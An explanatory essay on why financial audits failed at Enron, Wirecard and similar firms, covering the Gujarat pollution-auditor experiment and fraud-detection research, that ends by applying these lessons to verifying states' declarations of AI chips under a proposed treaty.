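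Prosecutors charged the firm itself, and in June 2002 a jury convicted it of obstructing the SEC's investigation. Clients had already been leaving, and Andersen stopped auditing listed companies that summer. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005) because the trial judge had let the jury convict without finding that Andersen's staff knew they were doing wrong. The law firm Perkins Coie (2005) notes that the court avoided evaluating Andersen's conduct. NACDL, an association of defence lawyers that supported Andersen in court, argues in *Arthur Andersen, LLP v. United States* that the whole conviction depended on one in-house lawyer's edits to a memo.

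Andersen's trial was about the shredding of documents, so neither the verdict nor its reversal settles whether the firm audited Enron properly. But the shredding does point to a conflict of interest unrelated to next year's fee, which is that auditors who have approved false accounts can't expose the client without implicating themselves.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Duflo and colleagues tested the argument directly in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the air and waste water, and report to the state's pollution regulator. The scheme already had safeguards. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row.

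Plants chose and paid their auditors, and many audits were a formality. Control plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were paid too little to have taken all the measurements they reported.

The researchers, working with the regulator, took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed about half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

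- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

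Late in the second year, the colleges also made repeat checks at some of the plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors there that they might do so. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported under each system with what a second team found.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
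| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings for the same particles that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants were over the limit for particles, while the repeat checks found that 59 percent were. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, as one would expect if they invented figures that were legal but not suspiciously good. If the plants had aimed just below the limit, the repeat checks would have found the same cluster, but they didn't.

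The new rules did not end false reporting, as the 39 percent shows, but they changed how audit firms reported. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and their reports were 18 percentage points less likely to put a reading within the limit at plants under the new rules. Better firms joining the reformed scheme therefore cannot explain the result.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average partly reflects a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14.

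Honest reports led plants to cut pollution only where a penalty was likely. The worst polluters did nearly all the cleaning up, so the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

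### Which part of the package worked

The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat checks, because every plant under the new rules got all three from the start. Duflo and colleagues thought the sample was too small to test each measure alone, and they expected that some would not work on their own. Without checks, an auditor can pocket a higher fee or share it with the plant. An auditor who is checked but not randomly assigned still has a reason to be lenient if they want to be rehired.

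The effect of the accuracy bonus is the easiest to separate from the other changes, because the bonus started a year later. When it began, reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This estimate depends on an assumption about how reported pollution would otherwise have kept falling, so it is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison. Repeat checks may also help on their own, since auditors at plants under the old rules reported more accurately when one of their clients had recently had a repeat check.

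Random assignment and central payment address the complaint about who chooses and pays the auditor, but there is no separate evidence for either. The reasoning for both is good, though the trial does not prove that central payment works.

The trial also lasted only two years, and the colleges might have begun to collude with auditors over a longer period. Pollution is easier to recheck than a large company's accounts. A second team can put a probe in the same chimney ten days later, but auditors need months to learn the company's books, so Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for financial audits. A state allowed to choose or veto its own inspectors could look for lenient ones, much as Gujarat's plants did.

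### Reputation, consulting and rotation

The main reply to the critics is that auditors sell credibility. If investors learn that an audit firm approves anything, its opinion is worthless to honest clients as well. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence of this even in Gujarat, where auditors with a reputation for accuracy charged more. They accept that reputation should work better in a market with a few large firms, such as financial auditing.

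Andersen's collapse can be used to argue for or against relying on reputation to keep auditors honest. The firm had some 85,000 employees and collapsed within months, which should frighten every other auditor. But Andersen had the same reputation to lose in February 2001, when it decided to keep Enron as a client. Deterrence works badly when the partner making the decision expects to benefit from keeping the client and thinks discovery is unlikely.

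Studies disagree about whether consulting fees compromise auditors' independence. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that American companies which bought more non-audit services from their auditors were more likely to just meet analysts' profit forecasts, a possible sign of manipulated earnings. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found that, at financially distressed companies, such fees did not make auditors less likely to warn that the company might fail. Both studies compared companies that had chosen how much consulting to buy, so their evidence is weaker than a randomised trial's. Research on credit ratings, where the company being rated usually pays, fits the critics' view better. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid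 agency had more business at stake.

Compulsory rotation forces a company to change its audit firm after some years. It limits the future fees an auditor could lose by challenging the company, and it means that someone new examines the accounts, but a new auditor knows the company less well. Myers, Myers and Omer (2003) found less extreme accounting adjustments at companies with long-serving auditors, which counts against rotation.

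Companies can get around mandatory auditor rotation, as Parmalat did. Italian law made it replace Grant Thornton with a new main auditor, Deloitte, in 1999. But Grant Thornton stayed on at some subsidiaries, including Bonlat, the Cayman Islands shell where the invented €3.95 billion later appeared. In Gujarat, the three-year limit on keeping the same auditor did not stop plants from picking a lenient successor.

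### What the reforms changed

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 ended self-regulation by the American audit profession. It created the PCAOB, which licenses audit firms, inspects their work and can fine or bar them. It also banned auditors from selling bookkeeping, the design of financial computer systems and several other services to companies they audit. The Act required independent directors to hire and supervise the auditor, and lead partners to leave a client after five years. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favor of requiring companies to change audit firms periodically, but Congress did not adopt the proposal.

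In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC. The Senate dropped that provision.

Germany responded to Wirecard with a law called FISG, most of which took effect in July 2021. European rules already required large listed companies to change auditors after ten years, but Germany had allowed extensions, which FISG abolished. Ending the extensions would hardly have affected EY, which gave Wirecard unqualified opinions for almost a decade. The law also restricted tax and valuation advice by auditors and cut a lead partner's maximum term from seven years to five.

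The change in liability may matter more. Before FISG, an auditor of a listed German company owed the company at most €4 million per audit for negligence, even gross negligence. FISG raised the limit to €16 million for ordinary negligence and removed it for gross negligence. Under the old limit, a large firm might earn more from a client over a few years than it could owe that client for a careless audit.

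Compared with the Gujarat package, both countries adopted one part and left out two.

| | Gujarat trial | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor | Researchers, at random | The company's independent directors | The company's shareholders |
| Who pays | A central pool | The company | The company |
| Who checks the auditor | Colleges that measure the pollution again | The PCAOB, which reviews selected audits | The regulator APAS, which reviews selected audits |

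The audit regulators' checks are also weaker than they look in the table. The colleges repeated the measurements at the chimney, whereas an audit regulator mostly reads the auditor's files and does not count the stock or call the bank again. Such a review could still have exposed the defects in EY's work on Wirecard, because many of them were visible in the files.

### EY after Wirecard

In April 2023 APAS announced that EY had breached its professional duties in the Wirecard audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined the firm €500,000, barred it for two years from accepting new audits of public-interest companies, such as listed companies and banks, and fined five auditors between €23,000 and €300,000. The sanctions became final in 2024. The fine was trivial for a firm of EY's size. The ban probably hurt more, although EY could keep its existing clients.

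EY's liability for damages depends heavily on how culpable it was. FISG does not apply to the old audits, so Wirecard itself must prove intent to claim more than €4 million per audit. Investors, who had no contract with EY, generally face a similar hurdle, although German courts can infer intent from extreme recklessness. A judgment printed in WPK Magazin (2026) records an investigator's view that there had been "serious failings" and that EY's unqualified opinion for 2016 was hard to understand, but serious failings do not by themselves amount to intent.

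Claimants pursue EY mainly because it can pay. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, creditors and shareholders have filed claims of about €15.4 billion against Wirecard's estate, which holds about €650 million. About 50,000 shareholders account for €8.5 billion of those claims, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice has ruled that these shareholders rank behind the other creditors.

Many shareholders had hoped to use a model case, in which one court decides common questions for thousands of suits. In February 2025, Bavaria's highest civil court excluded the claims over EY's audits from it (BayObLG, 2025). The procedure covered false information given to the capital market, and the court held that Wirecard's management, not EY, had published the accounts (Knauth, *Wirecard-Skandal*, 2026). In October 2026, the Federal Court of Justice rejected the appeals of the lead claimant and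 1,076 others. Investors can still sue EY individually for breaching its duties as auditor, and their lawyers want to resume the suspended suits (*BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard*, 2026). A 2024 reform extended model cases to auditors, but a claimants' lawyer quoted by MarketScreener said it does not apply retroactively.

Other suits are further along or never belonged in the model case. The investors' association DSW is suing for more than €700 million on behalf of over 13,000 investors, according to Aussiedlerbote's *DSW sues Wirecard auditor EY for damages*. A bank that had lent to Wirecard won a ruling that the lower court should not have suspended its suit, as the law firm Glade Michel Wirtz (2026) reports. Wirecard's insolvency administrator, Michael Jaffé, filed a €1.5 billion claim in Stuttgart, according to Reuters' *Wirecard lawsuit against EY claims 1.5 billion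 euros in damages* (2023).

Jaffé also won access to EY's case files in December 2025, when the Federal Court of Justice largely granted his demands (heise online, *Wirecard scandal*). This access may prove more important than the October 2026 ruling, because the files are the most likely place to find evidence of what EY's auditors knew. None of these rulings decides whether EY owes damages.

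## How the frauds were exposed

The frauds at Parmalat, Satyam and Peregrine ended abruptly, with a bank's denial or a confession. Wirecard survived five years of public accusations from journalists and investors, who began questioning its accounts in 2015. During those years, one of its own lawyers gathered evidence of forgery, in 2018, and the German authorities investigated several of the critics.

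### Journalists and short-sellers

In April 2015 Dan McCrum of the Financial Times began a series of articles on oddities in Wirecard's accounts. He worked mainly from published documents, so he could show that figures were inconsistent but not that a contract was forged or an account was empty.

In February 2016 an anonymous group of short-sellers using the name Zatarra Research accused Wirecard of money laundering and fraud, and the share price fell by about a fifth. A short-seller borrows a share, sells it for, say, €40, and earns €10 if they can buy it back for €30 before returning it. They lose money if the price rises.

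Short-sellers have a reason to exaggerate, but they also have a reason to pay for research that a company's other investors would rather not see. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, looked into whether Zatarra had manipulated the market and referred the matter to prosecutors in Munich. This was reasonable, because Zatarra's report was anonymous and its writers profited from the alarm it caused. But a self-interested accusation can still be true, and the authorities did much less to find out whether this one was.

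The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, reviewed how Germany had supervised Wirecard's accounts. At the time, a private panel called FREP made the first check of a listed company's accounts, and BaFin could step in afterwards. FREP was already examining Wirecard's 2014 accounts, which it had picked in a routine sample, when some of the allegations appeared. ESMA's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) found that the panel should have looked harder at Wirecard's receivables and at the allegations. FREP did not select the accounts for 2015, 2016 or 2017, and BaFin did not ask it to examine them.

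ESMA judged that both bodies had enough qualified staff, so a lack of resources doesn't explain this. Part of the problem was that BaFin's accounting team didn't know about some press articles on Wirecard, even ones that had sharply lowered the share price. The two bodies also disagreed about which of them was responsible when a company's accounts might be fraudulent.

### The whistleblower in Singapore

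Pav Gill joined Wirecard's Singapore office as a lawyer in 2017. Early the next year, a colleague told him that the regional head of accounting had shown staff how to fabricate contracts to make sales appear real. Gill and a compliance officer started an internal investigation and brought in the Singapore law firm Rajah & Tann. In a preliminary report in May 2018, the firm described signs of forgery and false accounting.

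Wirecard's head office then took over, and Jan Marsalek gained influence over an investigation into business close to his own. The suspects in Project Ring had been in a similar position two years earlier. Gill left under pressure in autumn 2018 and kept copies of his files. His mother contacted journalists, and the files reached McCrum.

On 30 January 2019 the Financial Times reported that a Wirecard executive in Singapore was suspected of using forged contracts, and further articles followed in February. Police searched Wirecard's Singapore offices. The newspaper now had internal emails and the findings of a law firm Wirecard had hired, which were much harder to dismiss than an outsider's reading of the annual report.

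According to The National, Christian Orth, a senior partner at EY Germany, told a parliamentary committee that the firm had responded to the allegations by adding staff and hours to the 2018 audit. EY concluded that the wrongdoing was limited to individuals in Singapore and found no evidence against the top managers in Germany. Orth described the extra note in the audit opinion as a signal to the public that EY was concerned. But the opinion was unqualified, so Wirecard could tell investors that its auditor had looked into the allegations and approved the accounts.

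### BaFin's ban on short-selling

On 18 February 2019 BaFin banned investors from opening or increasing short positions in Wirecard shares for two months. It had never imposed such a ban to protect a single company's shares. BaFin argued that the sharp price swings threatened confidence in the market. Munich prosecutors had also passed on a warning from Wirecard that short-sellers were planning another attack. In April BaFin filed a criminal complaint against two Financial Times journalists and several traders. The prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists in September 2020, after Wirecard had collapsed.

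BaFin had reason to investigate, because some traders had increased their bets against Wirecard before articles appeared, which could mean that someone had leaked the publication dates. But its ban on short selling did not help establish whether the contracts were forged, and it restrained the investors with the strongest financial reason to find out. Many shareholders also took the ban as a sign that the regulator believed Wirecard.

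ESMA had itself given the short-selling ban a favourable opinion in 2019, and its 2020 review covered only the supervision of accounts, not short-selling. The review found that some members of BaFin's market-abuse team had traded Wirecard securities, and that BaFin did not know what shares its staff held. BaFin had also reported to the finance ministry often and in detail, sometimes before acting. ESMA considered this a risk to BaFin's independence but saw no concrete evidence that the ministry had interfered.

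In 2019 BaFin also asked FREP to examine Wirecard's accounts for the first half of 2018. The media had questioned early in 2019 whether the partner business existed on the scale Wirecard reported, but the two bodies did not extend the examination to that business until October. Germany has since abolished the two-stage system and given BaFin the main responsibility for checking accounts.

### What KPMG could not find

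In October 2019 the Financial Times published internal spreadsheets naming companies whose card payments Al Alam had supposedly processed. When its reporters contacted those companies, many said they had never heard of Al Alam. Rödl & Partner later gave a similar check as an example of what EY could have done. Anyone with a list of the merchants could run this check by writing to them, without legal powers or access to Wirecard's computers.

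Investors now demanded an independent examination, and Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG, another of the four largest accounting firms. KPMG had to test only the specific allegations, including whether the partner business was real, whereas an annual auditor gives an opinion on the accounts as a whole.

KPMG reported on 28 April 2020 that it could not say whether the partners' revenue for 2016 to 2018 existed or whether the amounts were correct. It also lacked reliable proof, such as confirmations from the banks themselves, of about €1 billion in the trust accounts. The partners had not cooperated fully, and Wirecard had delivered some documents months late.

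A few days before KPMG's report came out, Wirecard announced that KPMG had found no evidence of manipulated accounts. This was misleading, because KPMG had not found proof that the revenue was real either. Investors focused on the missing proof, and the share price fell by about a quarter on the day of the report. EY had held equally inconclusive evidence about the partner business for years. Unlike EY, KPMG published its doubts and did not resolve them in its client's favour.

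### A demand for €440 million

By then EY was auditing the 2019 accounts. Orth told the parliamentary committee that the turning point came early in 2020, when EY learned that Wirecard had moved the trust accounts from Singapore to the Philippines. "That's when the fire alarm went off for me," he said. Wirecard had replaced the trustee and the banks while KPMG was asking for proof of the old balances, so the auditors had to start again and get confirmation from a new trustee and banks they did not know.

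EY received statements from two large Philippine banks declaring that the accounts were real. It also asked Wirecard to transfer €440 million out of them in four instalments. Wirecard kept putting off the payments, each time for a different reason, and none arrived.

EY then went to the banks' senior managers, who told it the statements were "spurious". Inquirer's *BPI, BDO* (2020) identifies the banks as the Bank of the Philippine Islands (BPI) and BDO Unibank. Both said Wirecard had never been a client. BPI suspended an assistant manager who seemed to have helped produce the false BPI certificate. The governor of the Philippine central bank said a marketing officer at BDO had fabricated a certificate for EY Germany. EY exposed the false certificates by asking more senior people at the same banks, as Deloitte apparently tried to do in its audit of Longtop.

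On 15 June EY informed BaFin and Wirecard's supervisory board. The chairman, Thomas Eichelmann, asked several times whether it was true, and said this would "pull the plug" on the company. Wirecard announced on 18 June that EY could not confirm €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its balance sheet. Markus Braun resigned as chief executive the next day, and Marsalek fled. On 22 June Wirecard conceded that the money probably did not exist, and on 25 June it filed for insolvency. By then its shares had lost 98 percent of their value in a week, according to DW's *Wirecard committed 'elaborate fraud' say auditors* (2020).

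The Philippine central bank also confirmed that the money had never entered the country's financial system. This check did not depend on any document from the company or its trustee. In that respect it was like the national figures on vegetable oil that could have exposed Anthony De Angelis.

### Why the transfer was a better test than a letter

The demand for a €440 million transfer was a challenge test, because a letter confirming a balance is equally easy to forge whatever the amount, but transferring €440 million requires having it. EY would also no longer have depended on the trustee or a clerk in Manila for evidence, because the receiving bank would have seen whether the money arrived.

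Wirecard also had fewer believable excuses. Bank secrecy can explain why a bank won't answer an auditor's letter, but it doesn't stop the account holder from moving the money. Wirecard had argued that it could withdraw the trust money at will, which was why it booked the balances as cash. If that was true, a transfer should have taken days. Otherwise, the balances should not have been booked as cash, even if they existed.

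Every missed payment made another trustee's letter harder to accept, without EY having to judge whether any stamp or signature was genuine. The missed payments did not prove that the accounts were empty, because a trustee might have been incompetent or a partner might have claimed part of the money. The bank managers' denials settled the question, and EY could have approached the managers without first asking for a transfer.

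Wirecard might also have passed the test with borrowed money. It owed its creditors about €3.5 billion when it collapsed, so it had been able to borrow on this scale. Splitting the sum into four instalments could have helped it. If the payments were equal and Wirecard could secretly send each one back to Manila, it would have needed only €110 million to make all four. To prevent both tricks, an auditor has to keep the money in the receiving account until the last instalment arrives and find out where each payment came from.

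Even a genuine transfer of €440 million would have verified less than a quarter of the €1.9 billion. EY could have asked Wirecard to transfer more. A company that really had the money in fixed deposits might have lost some interest by moving it, but that would have been a small price for checking a balance that made up a quarter of Wirecard's assets.

### The trial of Markus Braun

The criminal trial opened in Munich on 8 December 2022. The defendants are Braun, Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran Wirecard's Dubai business, and Stephan von Erffa, its former head of accounting. By the start of December 2026, the court had sat for almost 300 days without reaching a verdict. It plans to deliver one on 14 January 2027, according to the regional newspaper Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard*, though the date could slip. The prosecutors were due to make their closing speech on 10 December, and Braun wants a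 full day for his final statement.

Nobody at the trial disputes that Wirecard's accounts were false or that someone committed a huge fraud. The court has seen sham contracts and forged account balances. In May 2022, a civil court in Munich had already declared the 2017 and 2018 accounts void in a suit brought by the insolvency administrator, Michael Jaffé. The criminal court still has to decide who was responsible.

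The prosecutors say Braun and others invented the partner business to hide losses and keep getting bank loans, and they put the damage at €3 billion. Bellenhaus has confessed and supports their account on all the main points. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Urteil im Wirecard-Prozess in Sicht* reports that he told the court Wirecard's figures were "synthetic fictions". Von Erffa denies taking part.

Braun says the business was real and that Marsalek, Bellenhaus and others stole the profits without his knowledge. He says he would not have put most of his fortune into Wirecard shares if he had doubted that the business existed.

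If Braun is right that the business was real, it should have left traces outside Wirecard. Merchants would remember their payment provider, card networks would have records of the transactions, and the stolen money would have gone somewhere. Jaffé has found no trace of the missing money, which recent reports on the trial put at €1.7 billion. On 14 September 2026 the presiding judge, Markus Födisch, said that extensive inquiries had found no sign that the partner business existed or that anyone had embezzled its profits. He also found Braun's theory internally incoherent, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess*. The judges warned the defendants that, if convicted, they could lose what they had earned from the fraud, almost €39 million in Braun's case.

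These remarks contradict most of the theft theory, but what Braun knew is a separate question. Marsalek and Bellenhaus could in principle have deceived him about an invented business. His shareholding is weak evidence either way, because an executive who owns many shares also gains the most from false profits. No document has yet proved his involvement beyond doubt. The chat histories on his phone were missing when he handed it to prosecutors in the summer of 2020, and dozens of foreign witnesses could not be found or would not testify. The judges have made clear that they do not believe him, and he has been in custody since July 2020, but he has not been convicted.

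The verdict will probably make little difference to how EY's audits are judged, because Citadelle's letters were poor evidence regardless of whether thieves took the money or it never existed.

### Enron's last year

Enron's critics also began with published figures. In September 2000 Jonathan Weil of the Wall Street Journal questioned how much of energy traders' reported profit rested on their own estimates of what long-term contracts were worth. The short-seller James Chanos read the article, studied Enron's filings and started betting against the shares that November. He was struck by how little Enron earned on its capital and by its obscure notes about deals with a partnership run by one of its executives. In March 2001 Bethany McLean asked in Fortune how Enron made its money, and got no clear answer from the company.

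None of them knew about Chewco's reserve accounts. They had found reasons to doubt the quality of the profits, which is easier than proving that particular entities broke the accounting rules.

Jeffrey Skilling resigned as Enron's chief executive in August 2001 after six months. The next day Sherron Watkins, a vice president who had once worked at Andersen, sent the chairman, Kenneth Lay, an unsigned letter. She feared that Enron would "implode in a wave of accounting scandals" and described the problem with the Raptors in detail. She later met Lay and also spoke to a former colleague at Andersen, so the company and its auditor had her warning two months before the public heard of the losses.

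Lay gave the matter to Vinson & Elkins, Enron's regular law firm, which had worked on some of the deals. Enron and the lawyers agreed not to re-examine the accounting, even though that was what Watkins had complained about. In October the firm advised that no wider investigation was necessary. Congressional investigators released Watkins's letter only in January 2002. It is important evidence of what Lay had been told, but it did not cause Enron's collapse.

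Enron's collapse began when it announced losses on 16 October 2001. Over the following days the Wall Street Journal reported on Andrew Fastow's partnerships and how much he had made from them, and the SEC opened an inquiry. Enron removed Fastow on 24 October. On 8 November it withdrew its accounts going back to 1997, and the next day a smaller rival, Dynegy, agreed to buy it. But Enron then disclosed more debt due soon, and its trading partners began to demand cash. On 28 November the rating agencies cut Enron's debt to junk status and Dynegy pulled out. Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December.

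### Who finds frauds

Employees and journalists were important in both cases, but two famous frauds can't show how often that happens. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009; journal version 2010) studied the reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. It started from shareholder lawsuits, removed those that looked frivolous and traced who first brought each of the remaining 216 cases to light.

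The other main source is *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE). ACFE members described 2,402 cases they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025.

| | Dyck and colleagues | ACFE |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | American companies with more than $750 million in assets | Organisations of all kinds in 143 countries and territories |
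| Typical case | A company misleads its investors | An employee steals from the employer |
| Found through employees | About 17% | About 24%, through tips |
| Found by external auditors | About 10% | At most about 3% |

In the first study, the media and industry regulators each accounted for about 13 percent of detections and the SEC for about 7 percent. Access to information and financial rewards both made people significantly more likely to come forward. Gaining a reputation for exposing fraud seemed to be a much weaker incentive, except for journalists.

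The ACFE figure is weaker evidence against auditors than it seems. Ninety percent of the cases involved theft or misuse of the employer's assets, and only 6 percent involved false financial statements. The median loss was $104,000, which is usually too small to be material at a large company. Some of the organisations may not have had an external audit.

False financial statements are a fairer test of auditors. ACFE found that these frauds typically lasted 24 months before detection, twice the median for all cases, so many of those at audited companies would have passed at least one annual audit. This is only a rough indication, because the sample included only about 140 such cases and there is no count of the frauds that auditors stopped early.

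Both samples are also selective. A shareholder lawsuit requires a loss large enough to interest lawyers, and almost all such suits end in a settlement, so many of the "frauds" remain allegations. ACFE's cases come from members who chose to take part, and 43 percent of the cases it could assign to a region came from the United States and Canada. Organisations that hire a fraud examiner probably also differ from those that quietly dismiss the employee responsible.

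Crediting each discovery to one party is another simplification. Gill, the Financial Times or EY could each get credit for exposing Wirecard. EY was not the first to raise credible doubts, but it would probably get the credit if exposure means establishing that the money was missing.

### How many frauds stay hidden

Andersen's collapse let the same three researchers estimate how many frauds go undetected. From late 2001, new auditors took over Andersen's former clients, and regulators, investors and journalists examined these companies unusually closely. If fraud had been no more common at these companies than at others beforehand, any extra fraud found there must be what ordinary scrutiny misses.

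Suppose two groups of 1,000 companies contain the same unknown number of frauds. Ordinary scrutiny reveals 30 frauds in the first group, and intense scrutiny reveals 90 in the second. Ordinary scrutiny therefore finds at most one fraud in three, and fewer if intense scrutiny missed some.

Alexander Dyck said in the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds* that companies formerly audited by Arthur Andersen had three times as much detected fraud as others. This suggests that only about one third of frauds are normally detected. In an average year, about 3 percent of large companies were committing frauds that later came to light. Dividing that figure by one third gives an estimate of about 10 percent for all fraud, detected or not, with a range of 7 to 14 percent.

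The estimated share of corporate frauds that are detected depends on the method and on what counts as fraud. An earlier draft, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014), estimated that one quarter of frauds were detected and that one in seven companies was fraudulent. In the final calculations, the detected share ranges from 29 percent for frauds that auditors revealed to 52 percent for cases that led to SEC enforcement.

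The researchers tested whether Andersen's clients had been more prone to fraud to begin with. The clients looked no more fraudulent than other companies on standard statistical warning signs, though they had more debt and were concentrated in different industries. The scandal may also have led to more accusations, which is harder to rule out. A lawyer in 2002 may have been readier to sue a former Andersen client over a doubtful case, and a settlement would not show whether the company had done anything wrong. If that happened, the method overstates how much fraud stays hidden.

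The 29 percent also suggests that auditors can find more fraud than they usually do. Auditors revealed roughly three times as many frauds at former Andersen clients as elsewhere, with the same training and standards. The auditors who replaced Andersen had no past opinions of their own to defend and had good reason to fear being blamed for its mistakes.

### What detected frauds cannot show

Auditors' share of detections leaves out the frauds that audits deter, so audits can achieve a lot even when that share is low. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 companies would publish false accounts if nobody audited them, and that the prospect of an audit deters 150 of those. The other 50 still cheat. If 20 of these frauds come to light and auditors find two of them, auditors account for 10 percent of detections, even though audits prevented 150 frauds.

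If audits instead deter nobody, all 200 companies cheat, 80 are caught, and auditors find eight of the 80. The auditors' share is again 10 percent, even though audits prevented three quarters of the fraud in the first case and none in this one. Neither Dyck and colleagues' first study nor ACFE's survey can distinguish between the two cases.

Audits also stop false statements before they are published, and lists of detected frauds leave these out. For example, if an auditor makes a medical-equipment wholesaler remove €5 million of nonexistent pumps from its accounts before publishing them, investors see correct figures and nobody files a lawsuit.

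To measure deterrence, researchers have to observe how companies behave under different audit systems, including companies that are never caught. The Gujarat trial came close to this for pollution. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on the accounts of large companies. Investigators would have to establish the true figures at hundreds of firms without relying on the auditors they were testing.

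## Checking that declared AI chips exist and stay where they are declared

No state has yet declared its AI chips to an international inspectorate, so there is no record of such checks succeeding or failing. Failed audits can stand in for that record only as far as inspecting a state is like auditing a company. The argument from audits to chips has three premises:

1. The checks start from records that the inspected party prepared.
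2. The inspected party can influence the outsiders who confirm those records.
3. The inspected party has a motive to mislead.

If all three are true, records and confirmation letters give weak assurance, and inspectors have to examine the chips themselves. All three were true of Wirecard's trust accounts, but each needs some qualification when applied to a state's chips.

### How far the argument fits a state

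Millions of AI chips already exist, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, knew of no central record of where they are. Inspectors checking these chips would have to start with the state's own list, as auditors start with a company's books. They could do better with new chips, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. If inspectors recorded each chip as it left the factory, they could compare the state's list with their own, whereas EY had no record of its own to compare with the cash Wirecard reported.

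The inspected party's influence over outsiders is a bigger problem with states than with companies. Wirecard depended on a few helpful partners and a trustee, but a state can legally compel its utilities, customs officers and chip companies to help it, and it may own some of those companies. If inspectors asked a state-owned power company how much electricity a data center used, the reply would deserve little more weight than the state's own declaration.

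However, no state controls every link in the supply chain. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the leading AI chips, relies on factories in Taiwan to make them. China could order Huawei, its main chip designer, to falsify sales records, but it could not give that order to Nvidia. The United States could, so Chinese inspectors there would have good reason to distrust Nvidia's figures. The best party to confirm any batch of chips is a maker that the inspected state does not control.

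A state can also keep inspectors out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban large AI training runs and put most AI chips under monitoring. A council, initially just the United States and China, would approve challenge inspections, or visits on demand to suspicious sites. Because the council acts by consensus, either country could apparently block such a visit to its own territory. An inspectorate has no sanction of its own comparable to an auditor's. When a company refuses its auditor access, as Barry Minkow at first did at ZZZZ Best, the auditor can withhold its opinion, and investors can sell their shares.

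The draft treaty would remove one weakness of financial audits, which is that the inspected party chooses and pays its inspectors, as plants in Gujarat did before the trial there. American and Chinese inspectors would instead check each other's countries. But inspectors from a rival state may want to find a violation or steal secrets. Even an honest state therefore has reasons to limit what they see, so a state's refusal would be weaker evidence of cheating than Russell Wasendorf's refusal at Peregrine.

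### Which way each party would lie

Fraudulent companies usually overstate their assets to look richer. A state evading a limit on AI chips wants to seem to have fewer, and the simplest way is to leave a data center off its declaration. But it can't safely leave out chips that other states already know about, for instance from Nvidia's sales records or satellite pictures of a very large site, so it would have to declare those chips and then move some of them.

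This is diversion, and it resembles Wirecard more than Enron because the records list assets that are not where they are declared to be. Unlike Wirecard's missing money, which did not exist, the diverted chips are running somewhere else.

A state might even overstate its inventory. If a treaty required each side to halve the number of chips it declared at the start, a state with 100,000 chips could declare 120,000 and keep 60,000 instead of 50,000. States therefore have a motive to mislead, but whether they would gain by overstating or understating depends on how the treaty sets the limit.

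| What the state does | What is wrong | False claim | Similar audit case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out a data center | The list is too short | Completeness | Enron's unconsolidated entities |
| Moves declared chips to a secret site | The declared site holds too few chips | Existence | Wirecard's trust accounts |
| Reports working chips as scrapped | The list is too short | Completeness | Zhangzidao's starved scallops |
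| Declares invented chips before a proportional cut | The list is too long | Existence | McKesson's drug stocks |

### What a state would declare

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. They have an interest in showing that verification can work, but they also wrote out their rules in enough detail that others can check them for gaps.

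The rules apply to any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the threshold would exempt almost every private individual. A state would have these duties:

- Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, it moves all such groups of chips into declared facilities and submits a register. The register gives the chips' location, type and quantity, their serial numbers or other identifiers "where available", and the equipment connecting them. The state updates it at least every 90 days.
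- It gives 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, waits for approval from the treaty's technical body and lets inspectors watch the move.
- It keeps counting broken and surplus chips as working ones until the technical body certifies their destruction.
- It lets inspectors into the facilities and keeps the number of facilities small enough to monitor.

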